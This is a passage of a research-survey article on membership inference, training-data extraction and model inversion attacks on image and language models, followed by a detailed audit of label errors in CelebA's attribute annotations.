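The size of the training set also affects how much a model reveals about the pictures in it. Many membership inference results come from small models trained repeatedly on the same few thousand images. Such models usually leak far more than large ones that see each example once. Model inversion results on CelebA are also doubtful, because the usual test can count a reconstructed face as a success even if it looks nothing like the person.

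### How the likelihood-ratio attack works

The simplest membership inference attack measures the model's loss on a picture and guesses that the picture was in the training data if the loss is low. This works badly because a model will have a low loss on an easy picture, such as a clear photograph of a truck, whether or not it trained on that picture. A low loss on a harder picture, such as a truck half hidden by a tree, is better evidence that the model trained on it.

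Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, took this difference into account by judging each picture on its own scale. Their likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, has four steps:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the target, on random halves of a dataset. With 256 shadow models, each picture is in the training data of 128 and missing from that of the other 128.
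2. For each candidate picture, the attacker records the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct class, and converts it to φ = log(p / (1 − p)). This spreads out the values close to 1, and the results roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).
3. The attacker calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ twice, once for the models that trained on the picture and once for the models that did not.
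4. The attacker sends the picture to the target model and calculates

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out),

where N is the height of the bell curve at the target's value of φ. If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the picture was in the training data.

Suppose the target gives a picture of a truck a 99.8% probability of being a truck, so φ is about 6.2. The shadow models that trained on the picture average 6.9, the others average 2.2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is then about 2,500, which is strong evidence that the target trained on the picture too. For an easy picture, the shadow models that didn't train on it might average 6.5. The same 99.8% then gives a ratio of about 0.8, which is almost no evidence either way.

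The attack needs a lot of computing, but it is practical on CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues could train a model in six minutes and 256 models in about 26 hours. They also queried the target with mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each picture, which raised the share of members found from 5.6% to 8.4% when 0.1% of non-members were wrongly flagged as members. An attacker who trains all the shadow models before choosing which pictures to test, and so has no models trained on those pictures, still finds 7.1% of members.

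The attacker doesn't need the target's own training data. In a test with a larger collection that includes CIFAR-10, the attack worked equally well when the shadow models and the target shared no training pictures. It did worse when the attacker's pictures came from a different source. Carlini and colleagues also attacked CIFAR-10 models that someone else had trained and published. For one of these published models, using the wrong network design for the shadow models reduced the share of members found only from 5% to 4%.

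### Why average accuracy is a poor measure

Researchers can measure a membership inference attack by its true positive rate, the share of training-set members it identifies, and its false positive rate, the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members. Many earlier papers instead reported the attack's accuracy when half of the candidates were members.

An attack's average accuracy can hide a serious leak. Suppose one attack on a database of 50,000 people identifies 50 of them with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both average 50.05% accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone.

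Average accuracy can also make an attack look worrying when it can't reliably identify training images. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and used another 25,000 as non-members. The simple loss attack, which guesses that images with low loss are members, was right about 60% of the time. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, even though the attack should be most reliable on these. It was good at recognising non-members, because a model rarely has a high loss on an image it trained on.

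The table compares this attack with the likelihood-ratio attack and with an earlier attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual images. Carlini and colleagues trained a small language model on WikiText-103, a collection of text.

| Attack | Data | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loss threshold | CIFAR-10 | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
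| Unusual images only | CIFAR-10 | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Likelihood ratio | CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | CIFAR-100 | 82.6% | 27.6% | 11.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | WikiText-103 | 65.6% | 1.4% | 0.09% |

On CIFAR-10, the likelihood-ratio attack would correctly identify about 2,100 of the 25,000 training examples and wrongly flag about 25 examples that were not in the training set. The attack's average accuracy is slightly higher on the language model than on the CIFAR-10 model, but it could confidently identify a much smaller share of the language model's training examples.

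The same problem affects tests of defences. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) raises the concern that a defence can lower an attack's average success and still leave a few people exposed. Its tests build on the likelihood-ratio attack, because setting a separate threshold for each example greatly improves membership inference. Tests that use only attacks with a single threshold for all examples may therefore be too easy.

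Unusual training examples tend to be the most exposed to privacy attacks. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual pictures to CIFAR-10's training set and found them easier to detect as training data than ordinary ones, especially if they were mislabeled. In a hospital's data, the most exposed records might be those of patients with a rare disease, whom a leak may also harm the most.

### How often is an accusation right?

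A false positive rate of 0.1% sounds very low, but its meaning depends on how many candidates are members. If π is the share of members among the candidates, the share of accusations that are right, called the precision, is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take an attack with a true positive rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If half of the candidates are members, 98% of its accusations are right. If only 1% are members, the figure drops to 34%. In that case, 100,000 candidates include 1,000 members, of whom the attack finds 50, and 99,000 non-members, of whom it accuses 99.

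Membership inference experiments usually use equal numbers of members and non-members of the training set. In a city where only 1% of people took part in a medical study, most of the people an attack flags as participants could be non-participants. Being flagged would still raise a person's probability of having taken part from 1% to 34%. An insurer might act on that, even though it would be weak evidence in court.

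CIFAR-10 also has too few images to measure very low false positive rates precisely. With 10,000 non-members, a rate of 0.1% means 10 expected errors, give or take about 3 (the square root of 10). At 0.001%, the expected number is 0.1, so most tests would produce no errors. It would take a million non-members to expect 10 errors at that rate. Near-copies can also add false positives, because an attack may label a non-member as a member if a near-copy of it was in the training data.

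Researchers often choose the attack's threshold by looking at the target's scores and the true list of members, which a real attacker doesn't have. With 25,000 non-members and a permitted false positive rate of 0.001%, a threshold chosen this way can allow no false positives, because even one would be a rate of 0.004%, so the precision is 100% by construction.

### How much of the leak comes from overfitting?

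Many CIFAR-10 models classify every training image correctly and with near-total confidence. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) tested how much the attack depends on this excess confidence. They first copied the original training recipe. They then added common measures against overfitting, such as dropout and more varied changes to the training images. Finally, they took a network already trained on ImageNet and briefly continued its training on CIFAR-10.

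| Training | Clean accuracy | Test loss divided by training loss | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.3% |
| More measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from an ImageNet network | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

The more accurate models leaked less, so an engineer who only wanted high accuracy would also have removed most of the leak. If 1% of the records tested were members, the attack's precision would be about 51% on the first model, 22% on the second and 5% on the third.

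Those reductions are somewhat overstated, because a sensible attacker would change methods. A version of the attack that uses the same standard deviation for every picture did worse on the first model but better on the other two, finding 3.5% and 0.8% of the members. The third model also used a different type of network, so pre-training may not explain the whole reduction. The attack looked only for CIFAR-10 images, so it did not test whether the model leaked anything about the ImageNet pictures from its earlier training.

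The gap between training and test accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model leaks. The first model's gap was only about six points, but its test loss was 71 times its training loss. Carlini and colleagues found that one CIFAR-10 model was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same accuracy gap. They also found that, at low false positive rates, an ImageNet model with a 35-point gap was harder to attack than a CIFAR-10 model with a 10-point gap. The ImageNet model had trained on about half a million pictures, and the CIFAR-10 model on 25,000. Part of the difference in vulnerability could come from the attack, which used 64 shadow models on ImageNet and 256 on CIFAR-10.

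Jebreel and colleagues then took away the attacker's access to the true list of members. They set the threshold from the shadow models alone, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001%. The average precision was:

| Training | Half are members | 10% are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| More measures against overfitting | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
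| The same, starting from an ImageNet network | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

The overfitted model was so easy to attack that reducing the share of members made little difference. For the other two models, precision varied widely between targets, with standard deviations of 35 and 45 percentage points in the last column. An attacker with one target cannot know whether the threshold works for that target. The version of the attack that uses a single standard deviation did better here too, with 80% and 59% in the last column.

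The attack also identified different images from one run to the next. Jebreel and colleagues ran the experiment on the second type of model 12 times with the same settings, training 256 new models each time. For each run, they listed every image that the attack identified in at least one model. Any two lists shared about half of their combined images. Of the 4,833 images that appeared on at least one list, only 367 appeared on all 12.

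This is a serious problem for a company that runs one test and protects only the images that test flags. It also does little to protect the people in the data, since an attacker needs a leak only from the released model. The ranking of all images by exposure was more stable than the lists, so a company would do better to protect a larger group from the top of the ranking.

Differential privacy is a training method that limits each example's influence on the model and adds noise. Its mathematical guarantee covers everyone in the data, so no one has to guess who is exposed. But the noise also makes the model worse. *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* (2023) found that differential privacy weakened attacks on image generators but severely damaged the pictures they produced.

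### What happened on larger models

The likelihood-ratio attack is hard to test on a large language model because the attacker has to train many imitations of the model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test the attack. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and the largest trained on about 50 million pieces of web text.

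The main measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. When the models went through their training data once, as is common for large language models, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70, so the attack worked, but not very well. Weaker attacks that don't train imitations of the target model often do no better than guessing, so some of their earlier failures were due to the attacks themselves.

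Attacks worked better on models that had trained on the same text repeatedly. The attack AUC was 0.62 for a model that went through a full dataset once, and 0.74 for the same design trained twice on half of the data, which is the same total amount of text. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. CIFAR-10 models often train for dozens of passes, which helps explain why they leak so much.

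Hayes and colleagues found that larger models leaked more when the dataset stayed the same. When they increased the dataset in proportion to the model, leakage went up and down, and the billion-parameter model was among the least exposed. When they trained one model size for a single pass over the data, the attack's AUC was highest at about a million training examples and lower for much smaller and much larger datasets. It would therefore be wrong to estimate another model's leakage by scaling down a CIFAR-10 result in proportion to dataset size.

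The high-confidence guesses about which texts were in the training data were also much less reliable than on CIFAR-10. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one of the models, 713 were in its training data, compared with half of all the candidates. If only 1% of the candidates had been in the training data, only about 2.4% of the texts above the same threshold would have been. All these models are far smaller than the largest commercial ones, so the results are still limited evidence about systems in use.

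### Image generators

A diffusion model creates a picture by removing random noise step by step. In an early test of membership inference on such models, *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models* reported attacks on generators of faces and medical images that found 100% of the members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. The attacks became harder as the number of training images grew.

Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, found two faults in how researchers had tested other membership inference attacks. First, many of the models had trained on a small dataset hundreds of times over. A common CelebA test, for example, used a generator trained for 500 passes on 50,000 faces. Second, that test took its non-members, the faces the generator had not trained on, from a different collection, FFHQ, so an attack could succeed by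 telling the two collections apart.

To test this, Liang and You trained an ordinary classifier to separate CelebA faces from FFHQ faces without using the generator. They then repeated the comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used generator trained for one pass on about 600 million images. Here, both members and non-members came from LAION, the collection that the generator's training data came from. Each cell gives the share of members correctly identified, then the share of non-members wrongly flagged as members, on images that the attacker had not used to set up the attack.

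| Method | Small generator, CelebA and FFHQ | Stable Diffusion 1.5, LAION only |
|---|---|---|
| PFAMI, which uses the generator's loss | 50% / 1.9% | 1.0% / 1.1% |
| GSA₁, a classifier trained on the generator's internal calculations | 95% / 1.2% | 70% / 27% |
| Classifier that never consults the generator | 99% / 0.9% | 46% / 39% |

In the CelebA test, the classifier that used no information from the generator gave the best result, so the test provides little evidence about what the generator leaked. Researchers who take non-members from another dataset should first run such a classifier as a check.

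On Stable Diffusion, the loss attack did no better than chance. GSA₁ did better than chance, but it wrongly labeled more than a quarter of the non-members as members. If 1% of the candidates were members, fewer than 3% of those it flagged would be members. Liang and You conclude that these attacks are not reliable evidence for artists who suspect that a company used their work without permission. They add that a copyright claim requires output similar to the artist's work, and a yes-or-no guess about membership does not show that similarity.

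The CelebA test had both faults, so comparing it with Stable Diffusion cannot show how much each contributed. The attacks on Stable Diffusion were also weaker than LiRA, because nobody trained hundreds of copies of the model. A stronger attack might find more leakage, as it did with language models.

A generator can reveal some of its training pictures even when an attacker can't recognise most members. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini, Jamie Hayes and colleagues recovered training images from small CIFAR-10 models and from Stable Diffusion. This is a more serious leak than membership, because the attacker gets the picture itself and needs no list of candidates. In this case, an attack on CIFAR-10 pointed to a weakness that also existed in a widely used system.

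Membership inference and extraction need not affect the same examples. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified as training data. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A company that tests only for membership inference could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk of extraction.

### Reconstructing faces from CelebA

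An attacker can use model inversion without having a candidate picture. Adjusting the pixels of an artificial face directly often produces an image that looks like noise, because very many images can receive a high confidence score from the target model and few of them are faces.

*The Secret Revealer* (2020), by Zhang and colleagues, avoids this with a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into a face. The attacker searches for the numbers that solve

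min over z of L(f(G(z)), y),

where f is the target model, y is the person to reconstruct, and L is the model's loss. The attacker needs full access to the model to calculate how a change in z affects the loss.

In the CelebA experiment, the private faces that trained the target and the public faces that trained the generator came from the same dataset, so they had similar lighting, poses and cropping. Someone attacking a company's face-recognition door lock would have to find public photographs that resemble its staff photographs. A generator trained on celebrities might make every reconstructed employee look more like a celebrity. Some CelebA identities also include photographs of the wrong person, which makes it less certain which face is correct.

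Researchers usually evaluate the reconstructed faces with a second classifier, which can make the same mistakes as the target model. Both models may match an image to the right person even if it doesn't look like them, just as an adversarial example made on one model can cause errors in another.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. They produced images that look like random noise, but a second classifier assigned each one to its intended class with more than 90% confidence.

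*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) measured how often the usual test, which relies on a second classifier, goes wrong in 27 combinations of attack and setup. The false positive rate, normally the share of failed reconstructions that a test accepts as successes, was as high as 99%.

The 99% is the share of failed reconstructions that the test wrongly accepts, not the share of reported successes that are false. Suppose an attack makes 100 faces, of which 80 resemble the target. A test with a 99% false positive rate would accept nearly all 100, and about one in five of the reported successes would be false. If only ten faces resembled the target, the test would still accept nearly all 100, but about nine in ten of the reported successes would be false. Both attacks would score almost the same on the usual test. The 99% is also the worst figure from the 27 setups, so other published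 results may be closer to the truth.

The paper proposes using a multimodal language model, which can process pictures and text, to judge whether two faces show the same person. The model is less likely to make the same errors as a face classifier, but it can make others, so it would still be useful to have people check a sample.

*Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), a survey, concludes that no single measure establishes that an inversion succeeded. For instance, it reports that one defence roughly quadrupled the reconstruction error on the FaceScrub celebrity photographs while reducing accuracy by less than 0.4%. That is a good result, but the error alone does not show whether a colleague would still recognise the face.

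### How ten reconstruction attacks compare

Wen and colleagues tested ten reconstruction attacks on CelebA, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Eight target a model with a fixed training set. The other two try to recover data used to update a model, for example when several hospitals train a model together and share their changes to it. None of the ten reconstructed the training images exactly.

The table shows five of the attacks against a model trained on 20,000 CelebA photographs. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, so a low value means the reconstructions look like the training set as a whole. Mean squared error compares each reconstruction with the most similar training photograph, and a lower value means a closer match.

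| Attack | What the attacker has | FID | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-Face | The model | 337 | 0.126 |
| DeepDream | The model | 370 | 0.041 |
| DeepInversion | The model | 235 | 0.077 |
| Revealer (from *The Secret Revealer*) | The model and other faces | 93 | 0.088 |
| Inv-Alignment | Only the model's answers, and other faces | 358 | 0.039 |

The best attack depends on the measure. Revealer has by far the lowest FID of the five, and two later attacks that also use a generator did similarly well on CelebA. Inv-Alignment has one of the worst FID values but the lowest error, possibly because a blurred, average face is fairly close to many photographs. Even its error of 0.039 means a typical difference of about 50 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255, compared with the usual limit of eight for an evasion attack on CIFAR-10.

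The best attack also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, DeepInversion had a better FID than PLGMI, one of the later generator attacks (65 against 83). It was slightly worse on CIFAR-10 (132 against 123) and much worse on CelebA (235 against 85). DeepInversion uses statistics stored in the model and no other pictures, which apparently hurt it more as the images became more complicated.

Wen and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of training photographs that are the closest match to at least one reconstruction. For Revealer, under the same pixel-by-pixel comparison, coverage fell from 100% with 1,000 training photographs to 61% with 2,000 and 32% with 20,000. They take this as a sign that the attacks capture general features of the training data but miss the details of individual photographs.

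Every reconstruction has a closest match, however poor, so a coverage of 32% does not mean that the attacker recovered 32% of the photographs. The comparison also includes only photographs in the same class. If each person had a single photograph in the training set, any set of reconstructions with one face per person would score 100%. This probably explains the result for 1,000 photographs, where the model could classify a photograph correctly only if it had trained on it.

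## How accurate are CelebA's attribute labels?

CelebA's attribute labels contain far more errors than CIFAR-10's class labels. For example, researchers who checked a sample of faces labelled bald judged 43% of those labels wrong. Error rates differ widely between the 40 attributes, and often between the true and false values of the same attribute, so no single figure describes the labels' quality.

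Wu and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper that introduced CelebA neither describes the labelling company's method nor estimates its accuracy. Park and He (2026), in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, add that outsiders cannot tell who assigned the labels or how they settled doubtful cases. Researchers therefore know about the errors only from later checks. Wu and colleagues ran the most detailed ones, in three stages.

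### Do two people agree about a face?

Wu and colleagues asked two annotators to label the same 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA images for all 40 attributes. Each annotator saw only the cropped face and did not know the other's answers. They agreed on at least 95% of the images for only 12 attributes.

The two annotators agreed most often on Eyeglasses. They disagreed on only three images, all of people who had pushed their glasses up onto their heads. Most of the 14 disagreements on Wearing Hat involved scarves, visors and other head coverings. On High Cheekbones they disagreed on 512 images, about as many as random guessing would produce. They disagreed nearly as often on Pointy Nose (490) and Oval Face (466).

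High agreement is easier to reach on a rare attribute. If two people each labeled 3% of the faces bald at random, they would disagree on about 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8% of the images and agree on the other 94%. The real annotators disagreed on 1.8% of the images for Bald, which is better than chance, but 98% agreement is less impressive when chance alone would give 94%.

*Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) misreports these results. It justifies its choice of Smiling, Male and Young by stating that each had over 95% agreement in manual labelling. That is true of Male, but the two annotators agreed on only 86% of the images for Smiling and 83% for Young.

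This first test shows how well people can apply an attribute's name without a written definition. It does not involve CelebA's own labels.

### Do copies of the same photograph have the same labels?

Websites often reuse a celebrity photograph with different brightness or editing, so CelebA contains many copies. Wu and colleagues used a face-recognition network to find very similar pictures of the same person. They then looked through the pairs and discarded those taken at slightly different moments, which left 5,068 pairs from 3,094 people. Both pictures in a pair show the same face, so their labels should match, but every attribute had conflicting labels in some pairs, from 10 pairs for Eyeglasses to 860 for Pointy Nose.

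The number of conflicts also depends on how common the attribute is. Wu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the number of conflicting pairs by the number they would expect if someone had assigned the same proportion of true labels at random:

inconsistency = conflicting pairs / (2 × p × (1 − p) × 5,068),

where p is the share of images labelled true. A value of 0 means that the labels always match, and 1 means that they match no more often than random labels would. (Wu and colleagues describe the denominator as the pairs expected to agree, but their published values fit only if it counts the pairs expected to differ.)

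The correction reverses the order of Smiling and Pale Skin. Smiling has more conflicts, 196 against 144 for Pale Skin. But about half of the faces are labeled Smiling, so random labels at that rate would conflict in 2,534 pairs, and the inconsistency is only 0.077. Fewer than 5% of the faces are labeled Pale Skin, so random labels would conflict in about 468 pairs, and the inconsistency is 0.308.

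| Attribute | Disagreements between two annotators (of 1,000 images) | Conflicting labels in CelebA (of 5,068 pairs) | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointy Nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 |
| Pale Skin | 237 | 144 | 0.308 |
| Oval Face | 466 | 535 | 0.290 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | 0.193 |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |
| Goatee | 16 | 79 | 0.130 |
| Heavy Makeup | 181 | 249 | 0.103 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
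| Bald | 18 | 25 | 0.084 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | 0.077 |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 178 | 0.070 |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 0.022 |
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |

The Blurry attribute has the highest inconsistency, 0.529, but two copies of a photograph can differ in sharpness, so some of the conflicting labels may be correct.

Two new annotators could not agree on High Cheekbones, but CelebA's own labels for it are fairly consistent between copies. The original labellers may have followed a rule that the new annotators did not know. Park and He found a correlation of 0.68 between High Cheekbones and Smiling in CelebA, so the labellers may often have marked cheeks that a smile had raised. If so, a model trained on this label would learn to detect smiles as much as bone structure.

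### How many labels are wrong?

Two labels can match and both be wrong, so Wu and colleagues also checked CelebA's labels against the faces in the images. They did this for the 12 attributes on which their annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each attribute, two people examined at least 500 images labeled true in CelebA and at least 500 labeled false. When the two disagreed, they looked again and settled on one answer.

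The last column of the table gives the estimated share of all labels that are wrong. It is an average of the two error rates, weighted by the shares of true and false labels among the duplicate pairs.

| Attribute | True labels that are wrong | False labels that are wrong | All labels that are wrong (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goatee | 57.4% | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Wearing Necklace | 55.8% | 5.4% | 13.4% |
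| Bald | 43.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Wearing Necktie | 30.0% | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| Gray Hair | 17.0% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| Wearing Earrings | 17.0% | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Mustache | 9.6% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| Wearing Hat | 5.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Male | 4.2% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Eyeglasses | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 1.6% | 20.9% | 11.5% |
| No Beard | 1.2% | 39.2% | 8.4% |

Some of CelebA's attribute labels are accurate overall but often wrong for the attribute's rarer value. More than 98% of the Bald labels are correct, because most people have hair and CelebA usually labels them correctly. But so few faces are bald that a small number of mistakes makes up nearly half of the Bald=true group. For No Beard, the rarer value is false, and 39% of the faces labeled No Beard=false have no beard.

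Mouth Slightly Open (MSO) is different because its true and false labels are about equally common. In their main text and detailed results, Wu and colleagues give error rates of 20.9% for MSO=false and 1.6% for MSO=true, and their later correction of the labels confirms that MSO=false is wrong more often. Their abstract reverses the two rates, as does the published conference version. The abstract also gives the highest error rates as about 40%, although the rates for Goatee=true and Wearing Necklace=true are well above 50%.

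### Why are the labels wrong?

Wu and colleagues suggest several causes, though they call them speculative because nobody outside the project knows how the labelling company worked.

Some attributes have no clear boundary. Many errors for Goatee and No Beard involve short facial hair, which one person may call a beard and another stubble. For Bald, Gray Hair and Mouth Slightly Open, the labellers may have used a different definition from the people who checked their work. For instance, a definition of Bald would have to specify whether a shaved head counts.

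Cropping probably explains many of the errors for necklaces, neckties and earrings. The labelling company may have looked at the full photographs, while Wu and colleagues judged only what was visible in the cropped images. A correct necklace label would then count as an error if the necklace was below the edge of the crop. The 55.8% error rate for Wearing Necklace=true is therefore relevant to models trained on the cropped images, as many are, but probably overstates the error rate for the full photographs.

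In other pictures, nobody can tell which label is correct. A singer may hold a microphone in front of her mouth, but the mouth must still be labelled as slightly open or not. Wu and colleagues propose a third value, "information not visible", for these cases. They also considered some images unusable for any attribute, including corrupted files, painted or masked faces, and pictures with two faces. The remaining errors are ordinary mistakes, which are hard to avoid when a company has to supply eight million labels.

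### What happened when researchers corrected one attribute?

Wu and colleagues then wrote a detailed definition and corrected the MSO labels for the whole dataset. Under this definition, for example, a mouth counts as slightly open if a straw or cigarette is between the lips, even if the lips touch everywhere else.

Checking more than 200,000 images by hand would have taken too long, so they worked in rounds:

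1. They labelled the official test set by hand and trained several classifiers on random parts of the hand-labelled images.
2. They ran the classifiers on the other images and sorted these into groups by how many classifiers gave the same answer.
3. They checked samples from the groups with high agreement and accepted a group if its estimated error rate was low enough. Their overall target was below 5%.
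4. They labelled small groups with low agreement by hand and passed large ones on to the next round.

In total, they checked 60,858 images by hand, or 30% of the dataset. MSO=false labels fell from 104,657 to 73,704, and MSO=true labels rose from 97,942 to 127,932. They marked 797 images as "information not visible" and dropped 166 as unusable.

At least 29,990 labels must have changed from false to true, which is 29% of the original false labels. The earlier audit found only 21% of them wrong, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance does not explain the difference. The new definition, which counts doubtful cases as open, may explain part of it. Some of the classifiers' labels will also be wrong.

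Wu and colleagues trained four types of network on both versions of the labels. The table gives the range of their scores:

| Training labels | Test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 94.0–94.2% |
| Original | Cleaned | 85.2–86.0% |
| Cleaned | Original | 85.3–86.1% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 95.2–95.5% |

The networks that scored 94% at recognising open mouths, shown in the first row, were right only 85% to 86% of the time when Wu and colleagues tested them against the cleaned labels. The cleaning changed at least 15% of the labels, so a program that repeated the original labels would score at most about 85% on the cleaned dataset. The networks did about as well, which suggests that they had learned to reproduce most of the original mistakes.

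A network can learn labelling mistakes only if they follow a pattern, and the duplicate photographs suggest that the MSO errors do. If the errors found in the audit had occurred independently in each picture, roughly 970 of the 5,068 pairs would have conflicting labels, but only 178 do. When the labellers got one copy of a photograph wrong, they usually got the other wrong too. The duplicate test therefore misses most of the MSO errors, and a low inconsistency score is weak evidence that an attribute's labels are correct.

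Wu and colleagues also made heat maps of the parts of the face that most affected one network's predictions. When the network was trained on cleaned labels, the maps highlighted the mouth. When it was trained on the original labels, they highlighted a sensible part of the face for "open" predictions, but the area around the eyes for "closed" predictions.

The gain from 94% to 95% is harder to interpret because the first and last rows of the table use different test labels. Accuracy fell by eight or nine points when only the test labels changed, which is much stronger evidence of a problem.

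### How many images have at least one wrong label?

*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of CelebA images have at least one wrong label. It also concludes that classifiers struggle with many of the attributes because the labels are poor, not because the attributes are hard to recognise.

One third sounds alarming, but with 40 labels per image it takes very few errors to reach it. If each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the share of images with at least one wrong label is

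1 − (1 − e)⁴⁰,

which reaches one third when e is only 1%. The estimates for the 12 audited attributes add up to about 0.7 wrong labels per image. If those errors were independent, about half of all images would have at least one wrong label among these 12 alone. Errors probably cluster, since a patch of stubble can affect Goatee, Mustache and No Beard together, so the real share may be lower. But these are the 12 attributes that people find easiest to agree on, and there are 28 others.

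Thyagarajan, Snorrason and colleagues (2022) give a lower estimate in *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data*. They carefully reviewed 100 random images for only a handful of attributes, including Eyeglasses, No Beard and Smiling. They judged 15 images to be mislabelled and scaled this up to about 30,000 in the full dataset. With a sample of 100, the true share could reasonably be anywhere from 9% to 23%, or about 19,000 to 47,000 images. Including more attributes would raise the share.

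The figure of 30,000 came from the manual review, although the abstract of the 2023 workshop version gives the impression that an algorithm produced it. The algorithm was used to find the errors. It trains a classifier, uses it to calculate how probable each existing label is, and ranks the images with the least probable labels first. Of the top 100 images, 67 were mislabelled, 4.5 times the rate in the random sample.

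Ranking images is a good way to find label errors, but counting the images an algorithm flags can give a very low estimate of the error rate. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared a closely related method with a manual review of 40,000 test pages from another dataset. The method estimated that 2% to 6% of the labels were wrong, depending on the classifier, while the review found 11.8% wrong or uncertain. Systematic errors like those in MSO may be especially hard to detect this way, since a classifier that has learned the mistake will give the wrong label a high probability.

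In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) measured the accuracy of each attribute separately. For every attribute, three people checked 50 images labelled "true" and 50 labelled "false", and 85% of CelebA's labels matched their judgement. The error rate across all CelebA labels is not necessarily 15%, because the test greatly overrepresents "true" labels for rare attributes, and these labels tend to have the most errors.

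Their results also differ from those of Wu and colleagues on some attributes. The figures in the last column are calculated from the precision and recall that Terhörst and colleagues report.

| Attribute | Wu and colleagues: true / false labels wrong | Terhörst and colleagues: true / false labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 43% / 0.4% | 32% / 0% |
| Wearing Necktie | 30% / 1% | 28% / 2% |
| Wearing Necklace | 56% / 5% | 20% / 8% |
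| No Beard | 1% / 39% | 0% / 18% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 2% / 21% | 12% / 8% |
| Goatee | 57% / 1% | 6% / 8% |

The two teams roughly agree on Bald and Wearing Necktie. For Goatee=true, the gap between 57% and 6% is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 images in the smaller test. The teams probably defined a goatee differently. For MSO, they disagree about which value has more errors. Terhörst and colleagues warn that their figures reflect the opinions of three people and are only indications. Wu and colleagues checked ten times as many images per value, so their figures are more precise, but these also depend on the checkers' definitions.

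### Attributes with no fact to check

For some attributes, a definition would solve most of the problem. Researchers could decide whether someone counts as Young from an age limit, the person's date of birth and the date of the photograph. They could in principle measure whether a face is oval. But Attractive has no correct answer to compare the label with, so it has no error rate. Researchers can only ask whose opinion the label records and how widely other people share it.

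The evidence is mixed on how well people agree about the Attractive label. Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about it on 38% of the images. In a test by Terhörst and colleagues, three people agreed with 81% of CelebA's Attractive labels and with all 100 of the labels they checked in MAAD-Face, a newer dataset whose Attractive labels came from a model trained on CelebA. That model gave no label when its confidence was low, so the 100% shows only that people agree with its labels in clear cases.

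Park and He studied what the Attractive labels reward. They sorted CelebA's other 39 attributes into seven groups that tend to occur together, and assigned each image to the group it matched best. One group includes makeup, jewellery, smiling and youth. Another includes grey hair, baldness, facial hair, a double chin and neckties. The estimated shares of faces labelled attractive were:

| Group of attributes | Faces labelled female | Faces labelled male |
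|---|---|---|
| Makeup, jewellery, smiling, youth | 75% | 28% |
| Age, facial hair, weight, neckties | 6% | 10% |

In this comparison, the drop from the youthful group to the second group is far larger for faces labelled female than for faces labelled male. Park and He consider this consistent with a double standard about ageing, but not proof that labellers treated similar men and women differently. Few faces labelled female belong to the second group, and faces within a group can differ in many ways.

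A model trained on only the other 39 labels, without the photographs, predicted the Attractive label correctly 79% of the time, although only about half of the faces have it. A high score on this attribute therefore shows only that a model has learned the labellers' preferences.

### Photographs of the wrong person

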